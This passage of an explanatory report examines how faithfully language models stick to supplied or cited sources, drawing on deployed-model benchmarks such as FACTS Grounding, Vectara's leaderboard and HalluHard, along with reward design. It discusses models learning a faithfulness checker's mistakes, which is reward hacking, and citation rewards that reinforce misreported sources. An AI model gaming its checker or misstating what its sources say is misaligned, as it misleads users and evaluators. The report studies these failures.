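A developer who can reach a model only through a service that returns text has to rely on prompts. A developer with access to the model itself can also use context-aware decoding (CAD) or training, and the choice between them depends partly on how many questions the model will answer. CAD needs no training but doubles the computation for every answer. If a training run takes as much computation as 100,000 ordinary answers, CAD uses more in total after 100,000 questions, not counting the cost of the training data.

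A developer can also turn steering on for checked documents and off for web searches. To do the same with a fully retrained model, the developer would need a second copy of the model.

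## Evidence from deployed models

Most of the models trained in the experiments above had fewer than 10 billion parameters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also use rewards to train much larger models, and their released models could show whether the same problems persist at that scale. But companies rarely publish their rewards or training data. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, says that reinforcement learning teaches OpenAI's models to reason at length, try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. It doesn't describe a reward for following a document. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, comes slightly closer by mentioning that OpenAI trained the model to include only the context that matters in its output, but this concerns relevance rather than whether a document supports the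 output.

Released models can show how often errors still occur, but not which part of the training caused or prevented them, because even two models from the same company usually differ in size, data and rewards at once.

### OpenAI's own figures

The announcement gives Astra a score of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark appears to count misleading claims the model makes about its own capabilities rather than measure faithfulness. OpenAI gives no figures for Anthropic's or Google's models on this benchmark.

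The figures were also unstable. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed Astra's rate to 2% and Sol's to 9.4% on launch day, then restored the original numbers. Sol's rate was 2.9 times Astra's in the original numbers and 4.7 times in the changed ones. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs and setups. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card didn't give the number of test items.

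A second test uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI reports that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than Sol on these prompts and is less likely to repeat the flagged error. Choosing prompts this way can favour a new model. Suppose two equally good models each fail on a different 10% of prompts, and users flag only the first model's failures. On the flagged prompts, the first model would fail every time and the second far less often. If some of the flagged errors were Sol's, this effect could explain part of Astra's lead.

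The most relevant test for faithfulness gives the model a task that would normally require a web search, but with the search tool broken. A model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge the problem. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. This failure resembles over-answering, since the model lacks the text it needs, but a broken tool is much easier to notice than a missing sentence in an otherwise relevant passage.

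OpenAI measured ordinary factual errors in an earlier model. According to the news site AIgazine, OpenAI's tests used thousands of prompts that imitated real ChatGPT conversations, and a grading model with web access checked the answers.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

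The middle model made more errors than the one it replaced, so newer models aren't always more accurate. These rates measure whether claims are true, not whether a supplied text supports them.

### Tests with supplied documents

Outside tests come closer to measuring faithfulness. FACTS Grounding, part of Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), gives a model a document and asks it to answer a request based on that document. Some test items are private, which makes them harder for developers to train on.

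According to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, judge models first check whether each response properly addresses the request and then whether the document fully supports it. The first step guards against empty answers such as "Peru has a president", but a copied passage could still pass both steps if it contained the answer.

In March 2026, GPT-5.2 had the highest score, 76.17%, according to Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter about AI benchmarks. It therefore fell short on nearly a quarter of the test, even though it was given the document. The share of its claims that were unsupported could be much smaller, because a single unsupported claim makes the whole response fail. If a response contains 20 claims and each has an independent 98.6% chance of being supported, all 20 are supported only about 75% of the time.

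Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, tests how faithfully models summarize articles. It calculates the hallucination rate only from the articles a model summarizes, and it publishes the share of articles summarized as a separate answer rate. Both rates are needed to compare models. Suppose one model summarizes all 1,000 articles and makes unsupported claims in 100 summaries, while a second refuses 100 difficult articles and makes unsupported claims in 40 of the other 900. The second model has a lower hallucination rate (4.4% against 10%) but produces fewer faithful summaries (860 against 900).

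Vectara's test also shows how the tools for training and measurement can overlap. Its original leaderboard used the company's own checker, HHEM, and Nie and colleagues used a version of HHEM as their reward. A model trained that way could do well on such a leaderboard partly by learning the checker's mistakes. There is no evidence that a large developer has done this, but outsiders can't rule it out without knowing the rewards used in training. Vectara's paper *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes limitations in existing detectors and introduces a replacement called FaithJudge, which uses a language model as the judge and gives it examples of hallucinations labelled by people.

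### Real sources and unsupported claims

Released models often find their own context by searching the web. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested how well these models' answers match the sources they cite. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and every prompt to the tested model includes an instruction to cite sources for its factual claims.

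For the first three subjects, software extracts individual claims from the answers and searches for the cited sources, including full papers in PDF form. It then checks whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either check. In one example, a model cites the real paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and states that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

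For programming, the software instead checks each response as a whole for invented packages and functions. The table gives the hallucination rates for two models with and without web search.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
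| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average rate of incorrect claims, but it made Opus 4.5 slightly worse on programming and GPT-5.2 slightly worse on law. These rates are far above the 0.8% of incorrect claims that OpenAI measured for GPT-5.2, mainly because Fan and colleagues chose difficult questions and also counted a claim as wrong when its citation didn't support it. Both models date from late 2025, so their replacements may have lower rates.

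The results for research questions separate the two kinds of error. Fan and colleagues wrote these questions from paper abstracts, half from obscure papers and half from highly cited ones. The first two result columns below are theirs. The third subtracts the bad references from the total. Because a claim counts as hallucinated if either check fails, this leaves the claims that cite a correct source that does not support them.

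| Model | Bad reference | Claim not supported | Correct reference, claim not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| The same, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |

With search, both models almost always cited real sources. Among claims that cited a real source, the share that the source did not support fell from two thirds to about half for GPT-5.2, and from three quarters to one quarter for Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.2, however, claims citing a real source that did not support them made up nearly the same share of all claims with or without search.

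Only the results with search are directly relevant to faithfulness, because without search the model cites papers from memory and has no text to be faithful to. Even with search, a model may not have read what it cites. Fan and colleagues explain that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. A model that had seen only an abstract might fill in the details from memory, some of which might be true.

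The gap between the two models may also come partly from which sources they cited. Claude cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT cited more research papers, whose details are harder to check. The results are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's training teaches faithfulness better than OpenAI's.

The judge is also less reliable at checking support than at checking references. On about 120 claims labelled by two postgraduate students, it agreed with them 97% of the time about references and 88% about support. The students agreed with each other about support 92.5% of the time, so some of these cases are hard even for people.

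On the subjects that need citations, hallucination rates also tended to rise in later turns of a conversation, and 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later. A model's earlier answers are part of its context, so a model that relies on its context may also rely on its own mistakes, a problem that single-question tests can't detect.

### Why rewarding real citations isn't enough

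A trainer could easily reward a model for citing sources that exist, since a program only has to look up the title or address. But this reward is the same whether or not the source supports the claim. Suppose a model answers a question about Peru's new president four times, and three of the answers cite the real ABC News article. The table shows the GRPO advantages under this reward and under one that requires the source to support the claim.

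| Answer | Reward for a real source | Advantage | Reward for support | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took office in July (real article) | 1 | 0.58 | 1 | 1 |
| Won a runoff in June (real article) | 1 | 0.58 | 1 | 1 |
| Took office in June (real article) | 1 | 0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| Took office in July (invented article) | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1 |

The reward for citing real sources reinforces the wrong month as strongly as the correct claims. Once the model stops inventing articles, all four answers earn a reward of 1, so the model learns nothing more from it, however often it misreports the article.

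The citation reward would produce the pattern in GPT-5.2's results, but they don't show that OpenAI used one. Fan and colleagues compared the same model with and without search, so the drop in bad references came from access to search rather than a change in training. Search has a similar weakness to the citation reward, because it gives the model real web addresses without ensuring that the model reports their contents correctly.

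Rewarding support directly is harder. The two students took about ten hours to check ten responses. Software is much cheaper: search fees for the same ten responses came to about 11 cents, plus the cost of the judge model. But it checks support less reliably than it checks references. A trainer can avoid most of the searching by checking each claim against the passages the model has already retrieved, as Chen, Zhang and Cai did for medical questions.

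### Reasoning and model size

Users can switch reasoning off in some released models, but comparing the two settings may not be a good test of reasoning training. On legal questions without search, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of its claims with no reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three effort levels tested. DeepSeek-V3.2's average rate over all four subjects was 75.8% without reasoning and 76.8% with it.

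These comparisons change how the model answers but not how its developer trained it, so they can't show whether rewards for reasoning make a model more or less faithful. The controlled experiments on step rewards address that question more directly. Extra effort doesn't always help, partly because it leads to longer answers with more claims and references. Opus 4.5 cited more different sources at high effort than at low effort (1,073, up from 734), and its hallucination rate fell by only 1.4 points.

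Fan and colleagues also found that more capable models hallucinated less. Without search or extended reasoning, the average hallucination rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini, 71.8% for GPT-5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.2. Size probably explains some of the difference among the first three. The scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 came from better data, different rewards or something else.

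### Fewer errors through more refusals

A company can also lower a model's error rate by training it to decline more often. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks discourage this by rewarding guesses. In a 2025 post about their paper, OpenAI illustrated the point with two of its small reasoning models on SimpleQA.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
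| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On a leaderboard that counts only correct answers, o4-mini would score two points higher than the newer model, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. A very small penalty for wrong answers reverses the order. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, the newer model scores higher whenever 22 − 26c > 24 − 75c, or when c is above about 0.04. The newer model was also more accurate when it did answer, at 46% compared with 24%. Declining to answer can raise this kind of accuracy without any new knowledge, provided that the model declines mostly when it would have been wrong.

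SimpleQA supplies no context, so the comparison measures factual answers from memory, not faithfulness. A model that has learned to admit when it doesn't remember a fact may still answer a question when the passage it is given doesn't contain the answer. In Zhang and colleagues' survey of 39 models, over-answering was the more common error.

Fan and colleagues found a similar limit in a separate experiment with 350 short questions. Models often declined questions about invented artworks and papers but tended to guess about obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has usually seen some trace of an obscure paper, which gives a guess some chance of being right. A passage that covers the right subject but omits the answer may likewise lead a model to guess. GPT-5.2 declined more often with reasoning than without it, especially on obscure subjects, while DeepSeek's model declined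 less often with reasoning.
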